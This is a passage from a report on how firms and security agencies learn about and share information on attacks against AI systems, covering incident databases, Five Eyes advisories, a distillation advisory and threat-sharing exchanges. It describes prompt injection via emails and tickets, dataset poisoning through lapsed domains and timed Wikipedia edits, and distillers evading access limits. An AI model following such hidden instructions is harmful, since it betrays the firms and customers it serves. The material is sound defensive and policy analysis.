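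A firm that reports an attack mainly helps other firms, while it bears the cost and risks embarrassment. If the attack involved an AI agent, a useful report can also reveal sensitive information about the firm. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording the agent's messages, its memory and every tool it used, which could expose customers' details and trade secrets.

Firms may under-report incidents for fear of exposing intellectual property. An attacker might target a firm that is legally required to report incidents, hoping the report will reveal something confidential. Large companies can be cautious even with academics who promise anonymity. Two multinationals turned down Bieringer and colleagues' request for interviews after internal risk assessments.

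Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation as a better model. Its rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details and avoid punishing those who report. The AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but an attack counts only if it causes harm. If an employee cancelled a fraudulent refund just in time, the provider would probably not have to report it, although other firms could learn just as much from the failed attempt as from a successful one.

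### Gaps in the public record

Firms that want to learn from others can look in public databases of flaws. The best known is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which numbers each flaw so that suppliers, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list and CISA pays for it. The list works best for flaws that the supplier can patch in a named version of a product.

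Some flaws in AI products fit this pattern. EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that could expose a user's data, is recorded as CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft could fix the software around the model. A weakness in the model itself is harder to record, because developers can't always remove it completely and it is unclear when to mark it as fixed.

A weakness in one model can also affect dozens of products from different suppliers. *FLARE-AI* (2026) says that such cases are particularly hard to coordinate and that the existing system for disclosing flaws has no precedent for many problems specific to machine learning.

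Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, proposed dropping the word "vulnerability" for such problems. Reports would instead cover any "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside what a model's designers intended, and an adjudication process would be used to determine which reports were valid. This would capture more problems, but a firm interested only in attacks would have to sort them from other failures.

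Developers could help adapt the CVE list. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, the CISA official whose team manages disclosures for the programme, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

AI-related entries in the CVE list can be hard to find. For *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) built a system of AI agents to sort entries from 2021 to 2025 into flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain and flaws that let someone attack a model. An ordinary firm is unlikely to build such a system.

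GitHub's advisories have a similar problem, because no field shows whether a flaw involves a language model. Shifat and colleagues had to search for keywords and then read about all 133 affected software packages. They found that 84 existed mainly to run or manage language models, 16 often supported such systems, and 33 were essentially unrelated.

The researchers then examined 100 advisories from the first two groups, using a list of language-model risks from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. They assigned 44 to supply-chain risks, 20 to excessive agency (giving an AI system too much freedom to act) and 18 to prompt injection. Thirty-seven of the advisories involved more than one risk.

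The advisories classed these flaws under long-established types of programming error. One, for example, lists a flaw in a package called spacy-llm as code injection. That label is correct and useful to programmers, who already know how to fix code injection. But it doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw through a prompt template, so it is less useful to a manager who wants to know whether strangers can hijack her AI assistant with an email.

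Incident databases, which record actual events rather than weaknesses, have other gaps. In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) could assemble only 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new cases. Published accounts left out crucial facts about the company and its AI, so readers often couldn't tell how another firm could avoid the same attack.

Larger totals can be misleading. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which volunteers contribute to, held more than 1,500 entries in July 2026, by Bieringer and colleagues' count. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) puts the number of vulnerabilities on AVID's website at 40, all from 2022 and 2023. The difference is probably due to AVID's separate category of "reports", since several reports may describe the same vulnerability. AVID also focuses on AI development and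 doesn't cover problems that arise in use, which are the ones a retailer most needs to know about.

A standard form would make incidents easier to compare. Bieringer's team designed one and tested it by having three members separately describe the same five incidents. Their average agreement was 0.71 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels people share by the number of different labels they use between them. A score of 1 would mean identical descriptions. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55.

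The coders disagreed most about the kind of harm. They also disagreed about whether the same attack would work on other systems, which another firm would most want to know. ETSI, a European standards body, has adopted the form as the basis for a reporting standard. But the form doesn't yet cover AI agents, and Pustozerova and colleagues found no security reporting standard that does.

Better forms won't help with attacks that nobody detects. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists model theft and input manipulation among the incidents that firms still lack clear ways to detect or trace to an attacker.

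### Whether firms are right not to worry

Firms may know little about attacks on AI because few of them are at risk. The best evidence is Grosse and colleagues' survey of 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, which asked what outsiders could access. Of the 203 who answered all the relevant questions, about a third said outsiders had no access to their training data, model, inputs or outputs. About 44% said outsiders could send inputs and see the outputs but could not access the training data or the model.

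Other kinds of access were rare. Of the whole sample, 6.6% said their training data was public, and 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the inputs and the model itself, the combination that makes evasion easiest. The researchers suggest that they may have found so few incidents partly because few systems were vulnerable.

Attackers may also have easier options. Pustozerova and colleagues write that criminals overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen passwords and compromised software to sophisticated attacks on models. A manager with a limited budget could reasonably deal with the more common threats first.

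Even in 2023, however, some systems were more open to outsiders than they seemed. Among practitioners who said that outsiders could not reach their training data, about 42% had taken at least some of it from public sources. Someone could have tampered with that data before their firms collected it. Grosse and colleagues also warned that real exposure could be higher, because respondents could report only the access routes they knew about.

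The objection is much weaker for firms that now run assistants and agents. Grosse and colleagues did not send their questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so their results don't describe firms like the furniture retailer. Their questions about access also fit older systems better. A law firm whose assistant is available only to staff could truthfully say that outsiders can't query it. But if the assistant summarises incoming email, anyone who knows a lawyer's address can send text to the model. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also lists web pages, documents, support tickets and the output of other software as places where attackers can leave instructions.

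EchoLeak shows that such weaknesses occur in widely used products, but a weakness can exist without anyone having exploited it. The possible harm depends on what data the assistant can access and what actions it can take.

It is still unclear how often attackers exploit these openings. Pustozerova and colleagues say there are relatively few documented cases, but the studies they cite for attackers' preferences date from 2023 and 2024, before many firms had agents. There could be few documented cases because attacks are rare or because victims don't notice them. Researchers could find out more without relying on victims to notice attacks, either by searching many firms' old emails for hidden instructions or by setting up decoy assistants and counting the attempts to hijack them.

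### Which firms the claim fits

Grosse and colleagues found no significant relationship between how much practitioners knew about AI security and how much access they gave outsiders. They also found none between access and company size. Their statistical test was strict and could have missed a modest effect. On this evidence, the more exposed firms were neither worse nor better informed than the others, though they had more need to be well informed.

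There is reasonable support for the claim that exposed firms can be the last to know in two groups: companies that build their own models but keep model builders and security staff apart, and firms that buy AI products. The interviews show that people in the first group were not looking for attacks, though they cover only 36 people and an earlier generation of AI. Firms that buy AI products normally hear of a flaw after the supplier does, and sometimes after the researcher who found it. This doesn't prove that they are also the last to hear of an attack on their own systems, because they may see the damage before anyone else.

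The claim is plausible but still conjecture for small firms that let an AI assistant they bought read outside text and take actions. These firms are exposed and probably lack security staff, but the main studies of practitioners did not include them.

The claim applies only weakly to a factory that uses a model to spot faulty parts with its own cameras and trains it only on its own pictures. Its managers can reasonably worry more about stolen passwords, as long as they reconsider if someone connects the model to outside data.

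## Public advisories and joint guidance

Security agencies' public notices are free and require no clearance or government contact, so they are the official channel most open to a small firm that uses an AI assistant. But most of them give general advice rather than news of an attack, and officials wrote much of that advice for defence contractors, power companies and AI developers.

### How agencies make an advisory

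One agency usually leads work on a joint advisory. Its analysts draft the text from intelligence, investigations and companies' reports, and its engineers add recommended defences. Officials then remove details that would identify a victim or a source. They may also hold back technical details that would help other attackers.

Partner agencies comment on the draft and decide whether to add their names and seals. The NSA's *Exploitation of SD WAN Appliances*, which covers attacks on equipment that connects offices, lists six "authoring and co-sealing agencies" from the five countries of the Five Eyes. A seal means that an agency endorses the text, but that agency may not have seen the attack itself, so the number of seals doesn't show how many agencies have independent evidence of it.

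Many notices carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), an international convention on how far recipients may pass information on.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, such as its industry, but not the public |
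| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The NSA and its partners marked *AI Data Security* TLP:CLEAR, so an IT provider could forward it to every customer. Members of an industry's exchange could share a TLP:GREEN warning with each other but not post it on a public website, so a retailer outside the exchange would probably miss it. The NSA also restricts access to some documents on its advisories page.

Public guidance still has to reach the people it is meant for. CISA (2026) emails new guidance to subscribers to its bulletins. Firms that do not subscribe depend on a trade association, the press or their IT provider to pass it on.

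### Warnings about attackers and general advice

Some notices describe a particular attacker. In August 2026, a hospital association shared the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with other agencies. Officials asked readers who saw related activity to report when and where it happened, what kind of activity and equipment it involved, and how many people it affected. A hospital could include a hijacked AI assistant in such a report, but officials did not ask which model the assistant used or what text the model had read.

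Warnings about a particular attacker give defenders something to search for, such as an internet address or a file name, but they go out of date when the attacker changes methods. General advice lasts longer. Busy managers can easily put it off, though, because it gives them no reason to think that anyone is about to attack.

Most of what the Five Eyes agencies have published on attacks on AI systems is general advice:

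- In November 2023, Britain's NCSC and CISA led *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. It was mainly for developers.
- In April 2024, the NSA's AI centre and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run models someone else built.
- *AI Data Security* followed in May 2025, and guidance on AI in industrial control systems in December.
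- In May 2026, the agencies published their first joint guidance on AI agents. CISA and the NSA added further advice in October.

### *AI Data Security* in detail

The agencies' first stated goal was to "raise awareness of the potential risks related to data security". They divided those risks into three areas: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift.

Poisoning through the supply chain can be very cheap. Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses. If the owner of a listed site lets its domain name lapse, an attacker can buy the name and put different pictures there. Developers who later download the dataset get the attacker's pictures. According to the NSA and its co-authors, about $1,000 would often buy enough lapsed domains to poison a dataset effectively, and $60 could be enough for COYO-700M.

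The defence is also cheap. Whoever compiles the list can publish each picture's hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Developers can then discard any picture that doesn't match its hash.

Attackers can use a similar trick on Wikipedia, which releases copies of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who edits a page just before it is copied can get false text into the release, even if volunteers correct the live page an hour later. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

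These findings came from 2023 research, two years before the agencies' guidance. Officials had no secret source to protect, so secrecy does not explain the delay. Specialists could already have read the research, but the guidance may have been the first warning for managers who don't follow such research.

The agencies include poisoning and altered inputs under maliciously modified data, but also duplicate records and statistical bias, which usually arise without an attacker. Data drift, which is not an attack either, occurs when the world changes and a model's training data no longer resembles the data it receives. For example, a fraud filter trained before a shop began selling abroad might start flagging honest foreign customers.

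The agencies included drift partly because staff can confuse it with poisoning. They suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from drift, and abrupt ones from an attack. This is a useful first check, but an attacker could poison data slowly, and a backdoor would not show up in ordinary results.

### What a small firm could do with it

The agencies make ten general recommendations. The furniture retailer, which bought its assistant, could follow a few of them without a specialist:

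- list the data the assistant can read, and mark what is sensitive, such as customers' addresses
- remove its access to anything it doesn't need
- ask the supplier for a certificate covering its training data
- check its answers and refunds regularly for sudden changes

Other recommendations are meant for organisations that train models or run their own systems, so they would be of little use to the retailer. They include secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor), digital signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and training a model across several separate datasets.

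Some of the advice is hard for any customer to follow. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it for now. The retailer doesn't train models, but the language model inside its assistant was almost certainly trained on such data. The agencies also accept that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering out malicious data at that scale, and call the work "a best-effort endeavor".

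The retailer might not realise that the guidance applies to it. The agencies wrote the guidance for organisations that use AI in their daily work, but the examples they name are defence contractors, federal agencies, and the owners of national security systems and critical infrastructure. The three risk areas also don't include prompt injection, the attack the retailer has most reason to worry about.

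### The 2026 guidance on AI agents

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which all six Five Eyes cyber agencies wrote together, gives prompt injection more attention. Early on, it describes an attacker who puts instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox downloads malware.

They sort the dangers into five groups:

- privilege: the agent can do more than its job requires
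- design and configuration: for example, the system checks permissions only when it starts
- behaviour: the agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or someone tricks it
- structure: a fault in one agent or tool spreads to others
- accountability: people can't work out what the agent did, or who should answer for it

In one of the agencies' scenarios, which resembles the retailer's situation, a company uses an agent to sort customers' support tickets and look up their accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier without checking what the tool can do. An attacker breaks into the tool, gets the agent to use account functions that should need fresh approval each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

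In another scenario, an attacker exploits a purchasing agent's broad permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action, so security staff who search only for strange logins would miss the attack.

The agencies recommend that organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The retailer could follow this advice in an afternoon by switching off automatic refunds, but it might not, since those refunds may be the reason it bought the assistant.

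The guidance is also long, at 30 pages according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). The agencies advise firms to handle AI risks within their existing security programme. That makes sense for a bank, but a firm whose programme consists of one person and an antivirus subscription has little to build on.

### Distillation as a test of speed

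The distillation campaigns are the clearest case of agencies publicly naming attackers and describing attacks on AI systems. Several of the dates are public, so readers can see how long it took to issue the warning.

The agencies trace the activity to at least late 2024. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google published its own findings on distillation around the same time.

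On 23 February, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

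The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. In it, the science adviser Michael Kratsios accused mostly Chinese groups of using disguised accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, but the memo did not name the companies responsible (Defense One, 2026). Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's AI labs. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies Anthropic had named, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

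That summer, Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* dates the accusation to June, while Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* dates it to July.

The NSA, CISA and the FBI published joint advisory AA26-251A on 8 September 2026. It came about 21 months after the earliest activity, 197 days after Anthropic's report and 138 days after the White House memo.

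These dates do not show when the agencies found out. Officials may also have warned developers privately, as Kratsios had promised. The agencies could work faster when evidence was recent, since the advisory includes an allegation about Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only 91 days earlier. But the advisory came too late for anyone relying on public warnings to prevent much of the copying it describes. According to the agencies, several of the Chinese companies had already used the copied answers to train models.

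### What the agencies allege

The agencies named six companies. The table combines the allegations reported in CyberScoop, SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, from late 2024 | Written-out reasoning, legal work, tasks for agents |
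| Moonshot AI | 18 American models, including Fable 5, from mid-2025 | Coding, maths, image analysis |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Customer service and agents' work |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Coding and written-out reasoning |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5, from late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding, reasoning and agents' work |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Written-out reasoning |

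Written-out reasoning is valuable because a rival's model can learn from it how to reach an answer, as well as the answer itself. Providers restrict access to this reasoning, so DeepSeek allegedly asked models to explain their thinking step by step. MiniMax allegedly also used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's coding assistant that it was a MiniMax product.

The companies reportedly bought access through "transfer stations", grey-market resellers that offer American models at a fraction of the official price. They also shared premium subscriptions among teams and used software that stripped identifying details from requests. Because they spread the requests across several providers, no single provider saw the whole campaign.

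The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development, "not merely a supplement". Such reliance is harder to establish than the copying itself, and months earlier Just Security had written that public evidence didn't yet show how much any particular Chinese lab depended on distillation. The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the work, but SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that Beijing directed it.

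They also called the widely quoted $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek-V3 misleading because it left out the cost of data from distillation. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and most of the American models it allegedly copied, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out in 2025, so they could have helped only later versions. The criticism of the figure therefore depends mostly on alleged copying from GPT-4 models in late 2024. DeepSeek had itself said that the figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research.

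### The three recommendations

The first recommendation in CISA's notice, reprinted in Manufacturing Business Technology as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, is that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, prompts and networks. One sign is a new account that immediately reaches its maximum usage, whereas most customers build up slowly. Detecting such activity is difficult at scale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AP (2026) in April that it would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack".

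Second, developers should subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, for instance by making the reasoning shallower. An account holder who knew about the change would open another account. The agencies say developers should inform safety researchers and outside testers of such changes, but developers first have to distinguish these users from distillers. A business that sends thousands of similar questions for honest reasons could get worse answers without knowing it.

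Third, model developers, cloud companies and resellers should share intelligence so that they can connect the pieces of a campaign. SecureWorld notes that the agencies did not say who should organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

### China's response

China rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations and smears, and said China's AI came from "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". The Chinese embassy had called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

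In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) notes that the ministry did not address any of the allegations about individual companies or dispute the account of how they routed requests. The companies had not publicly rebutted the allegations either. Their silence doesn't prove the allegations, and outsiders can't check the underlying account records. American developers that compete with the accused companies hold many of those records.

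### What developers learned from the advisory

Anthropic had already disclosed much of what the agencies published in its own February report. It named three of the six companies and described the resellers, the prompts asking for written-out reasoning and MiniMax's 24-hour switch. It also called for companies and governments to work together, and said it was already sharing technical details with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

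The agencies added three companies to Anthropic's list and said which models each company had targeted. They also described four tactics missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, including using software to choose the cheapest route for each request. Smaller developers with no investigators of their own probably gained the most from this information. OpenAI and Anthropic could have learned which of their rivals had faced the same attackers, but they may have supplied some of the evidence themselves.

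The advisory also gave the accusations official backing, which may have been its main value. A joint statement by three agencies carries more weight with allied governments and cloud companies than a company's report about its competitors, which is easy to dismiss as self-interested. However, the advisory also served the administration's wider campaign against Chinese distillation.

Firms that only use AI had less to gain from the advisory. Two days after the agencies published it, WaterISAC, an exchange for American water companies, sent it to its members. In *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), WaterISAC told them that the advice was meant for developers and fell outside their usual concerns. Its analyst suggested one practical use that few people without a security background would have seen, which was to ask prospective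 AI suppliers how they detect account abuse and data extraction.

### The June 2026 joint statement

The six heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies signed *The AI shift in cyber risk* on 22 June 2026, warning business leaders that AI was making cyber attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. They expected the most advanced models to transform hacking and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

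They recommended five actions:

- reduce the number of systems that outsiders can reach
- install security updates faster
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates
- tighten control over who can access what
- prepare and test plans for incidents

The agency heads acknowledged that none of the five measures was new. They are sensible defences against AI-enabled attacks, and some would also limit the damage from an attack on an AI system. But none deals specifically with AI systems, so a board could carry out all five without asking whether the company's AI assistant might follow instructions in a stranger's email.

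The agency heads also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find weaknesses and monitor unusual behaviour. The statement does not warn that a security tool that reads emails and logs is itself open to prompt injection, because attackers can write part of what it reads. Seven weeks earlier, the same agencies had advised using AI agents only for low-risk tasks. They left organisations to work out that they could follow both pieces of advice by choosing tools that can raise an alarm but not change anything.

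Canada and New Zealand promoted the statement at home. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) stressed AI's ability to find and exploit flaws at unprecedented speed, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) repeated the call to act before an incident becomes a crisis. The statement, signed by the agencies' leaders and addressed to executives, was about attacks that use AI. This doesn't prove that officials neglect attacks on AI systems, since the longer May guidance covered those in detail.

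### Warnings from other governments

In August 2025, China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, warned the public about data poisoning on its WeChat account. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text was false. The ministry called for closer supervision of data sources and regular data cleaning.

The Chinese ministry's post covered the same subject as the American *AI Data Security* had three months earlier, but it was a short message for ordinary phone users rather than a technical document for organisations. It probably reached more people but gave firms fewer instructions. Neither publication attributed model poisoning to a particular attacker, so neither is evidence of how often it happens.

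Britain's NCSC gave a blunter warning about prompt injection in December 2025. It argued that developers might never fully prevent the attack, and advised them to limit what a hijacked system could do. The retailer could apply this advice by assuming that someone will eventually fool the assistant and setting the refund limit accordingly.

### Whether firms read advisories and act on them

No survey appears to have asked firms whether they have read official guidance on attacks on AI. British surveys of general cyber guidance give a rough idea of its likely reach. SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience* reports results from the 2025 government survey, in which only 1% of businesses had named the NCSC as a source of advice. When interviewers named particular schemes, more businesses recognised them:

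| Scheme | Businesses that had heard of it |
|---|---|
| Cyber Aware, a public campaign on basic precautions | 30% |
| 10 Steps to Cyber Security, a guide for organisations | 17% |
| Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic defences | 17% |
| Cyber Governance Code of Practice, for company boards | 16% |

Even these figures may overstate awareness. The governance code was less than a year old at the time, yet businesses recognised it almost as often as Cyber Essentials, which dates from 2014. Some respondents may have said yes because the name sounded familiar. Hearing of a scheme is also much easier than reading a 30-page guide to AI agents.

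Consultants and IT providers could pass on official advice, but the smallest firms are the least likely to ask them for advice. In the same survey, 51% of medium-sized businesses had done so, compared with 39% of small businesses and 24% of businesses with fewer than ten staff.

Greater recognition of the government's campaigns has not brought better protection. Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026* notes that more businesses had heard of the campaigns than a year earlier, but small firms had carried out fewer risk assessments and had fewer written policies.

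The evidence on software flaws is better because researchers can scan the internet to see who has installed a fix. In 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues tested whether direct warnings helped. They emailed the operators of some vulnerable machines and waited before emailing the rest. After about a week, 39.5% of the first group had begun to fix the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second. The emails made a clear difference even though the second group could have learned about Heartbleed from worldwide news coverage, but most of the people who received them had not acted by then.

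Official lists of security flaws may also help get them fixed sooner. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The security company Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. Some of that gap probably reflects how serious the listed flaws are, since firms would fix serious ones first anyway.

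Attackers also read public advisories, and can act on them much faster than defenders. SANS, a security training organisation, described a group linked to Russian military intelligence that began exploiting an Office flaw within 24 hours of Microsoft's emergency advisory in January 2026. A public warning about a flaw in an AI assistant could also prompt attackers to exploit it quickly, and customers would be at a disadvantage if the supplier had no fix.

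It is harder to measure whether firms act on advice about AI, because an external scan can't show whether a retailer has limited the refunds its AI assistant can issue. Researchers could adapt the Heartbleed experiment. With members' consent, a trade association could send half of them a one-page warning about hidden instructions. A month later, it could send every member's assistant a test email containing a harmless hidden instruction and count how many assistants followed the instruction.

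## Exchanges of threat information between firms and agencies

Agencies use advisories to inform the public about threats. In an exchange, firms also report attacks they have seen, and in return they learn about attacks on other members. Since 2024, companies and American agencies have set up or proposed at least six exchanges for AI threats or flaws. Only some cover attacks on AI systems, and none seems designed for a small firm that has bought an AI assistant.

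### Why firms may not report

Suppose two furniture retailers, A and B, use similar AI assistants. If one reports an attack, the other can block it and save £3,000. The report costs the sender £1,000 in staff time and legal advice. Each firm has to decide whether to report without knowing what the other will do. The table shows their gains and losses in thousands of pounds, with A's first.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
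|---|---|---|
| A reports | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A stays silent | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B reports, A makes £3,000 by staying silent and £2,000 by reporting. If B stays silent, A makes nothing by staying silent and loses £1,000 by reporting. So A does better by staying silent whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore make nothing, when they could have made £2,000 each by reporting. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever a report costs the sender something but is worth more than that to the recipient.

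Now suppose the exchange shows reports only to firms that contribute their own.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| A stays silent | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

A firm can no longer profit from the other's reports by staying silent. But A still loses £1,000 if it reports and B doesn't, so they may both wait for the other to start. If p is the chance that B will report, A gains on average from reporting when 3p − 1 is above zero, or when p is more than one in three.

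An agency could remove that doubt by giving every contributor some reports of its own. If these were worth £2,000, A would gain by reporting even if B never did. But if the threat of a lawsuit raised the cost of a report above £3,000, firms would lose money even when both reported. Exchanges therefore also try to lower the cost by hiding the sender's name and seeking legal protection.

Real firms also deal with each other for years, and contacts may stop confiding in security staff who share nothing in return. This risk can keep firms sharing reports without any formal rule.

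A contribution rule also has a serious drawback, because a firm can only report an attack it has noticed. With the invented figures used earlier for 1,000 firms, a typical firm would notice an attack on its AI about once in 200 years, so the rule would shut out nearly all firms, including those that most need the information. It could also encourage members to send in worthless reports to keep their access.

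### Two economic models

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each choose a security budget. In simplified notation, the first firm tries to minimise:

expected cost = x₁ + P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two budgets, θ₂ is the fraction of its security knowledge that the second firm shares, P is the first firm's chance of a breach, and L is what a breach would cost it.

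Gordon and his colleagues found that firms that share information spend less on security, because each can use the other's knowledge to reach its old level of security for less money. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on how strongly the shared knowledge reduces the chance of a breach. Unless firms have some added incentive to share, each will try to take information without giving any.

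A firm can gain by withholding threat information even when sharing it costs nothing directly. Suppose two firms, A and B, each need protection worth £90,000, and when a firm shares what it learns, the other gets protection worth half of what the first spent. If both share, each can spend £60,000 and get another £30,000 worth of protection from its partner. If A stops sharing, B has to spend the full £90,000. A still gets £45,000 worth of protection from B, so it needs to spend only £45,000 itself. If B then stops sharing too, both have to spend £90,000.

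*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the analysis. It models two firms that sell competing products, decide how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set prices. Better security attracts customers, but shared information may leak and drive some away. Under these assumptions, sharing and spending reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier model sharing partly replaces spending. Sharing is most valuable to large firms and to firms whose products are close substitutes.

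The leading AI developers are large and sell similar products, so the second model may help explain why they formed an exchange early. It fits the furniture retailer less well, because customers choose a shop for its furniture and will probably never learn how it protects its assistant. Both papers are purely theoretical and assume that firms have knowledge to share.

### What happens to a report

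An ISAC usually accepts firms from one industry, charges a membership fee and makes members sign confidentiality rules. If the furniture retailer belonged to one and found the fake receipt that had hijacked its assistant, its staff might submit:

- the hidden sentence and the kind of file that contained it
- the name and version of the assistant
- what the assistant did, and when
- how the staff stopped it

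The ISAC's analysts would remove the retailer's name from the report, compare it with others and choose a Traffic Light Protocol label to limit who could see it. Members would then receive the sentence, with advice to search their emails for it and to stop their assistants from opening attachments until the supplier fixed the problem.

A report of an attack on an AI assistant is harder to anonymise than an ordinary threat report. A hacker's internet address contains no information about the victim, but an assistant's conversation may include the victim's products, prices or refund policy, and competitors could easily guess whose it was. If analysts removed all those details, other members might no longer be able to tell whether the same attack would have worked on their own assistants.

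### Exchanges that cover AI

| Exchange | Who can take part | What members get | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook | Partners in a CISA programme for companies | Warnings and help from CISA | Published January 2025; use unknown |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | Private reports on flaws, threats and worrying capabilities | Operating |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone can report; MITRE chooses who gets the data | Anonymised incident data | Open since October 2024; use unknown |
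| AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure operators | Threat information and intelligence | Proposed July 2025; apparently not open |
| Gold Eagle | AI developers, infrastructure operators, open-source programmers | Confirmed software flaws and fixes | Operating since July 2026 |
| SAFE | Not settled | Guidance, tests and detection rules | Proposed August 2026 |

CISA wrote its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a programme in which the agency plans defences with companies. It had first rehearsed AI incidents with some of those partners. CISA's announcement said the playbook guides partners on voluntarily reporting incidents and flaws in AI systems, and describes what the agency will do with the reports. Of the government arrangements, this one fits attacks on AI systems best. Other organisations can email CISA to ask to join the collaborative.

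However, CISA has since lost about a third of its staff. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reported that President Trump had also ended an important mechanism for working with companies and frozen many partnerships with infrastructure operators. The playbook may still be official policy, but no published data show how many AI incidents companies have reported under it.

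The Frontier Model Forum's exchange has a much narrower membership: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meserole told Congress that all six had joined a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities unique to the most advanced models. These companies can see distillation and jailbreaks in their own traffic, so they probably have more to tell each other than members of any other exchange. Meserole did not say how often they share information. Smaller developers and firms that only use AI can read what the Forum publishes but not what members tell each other.

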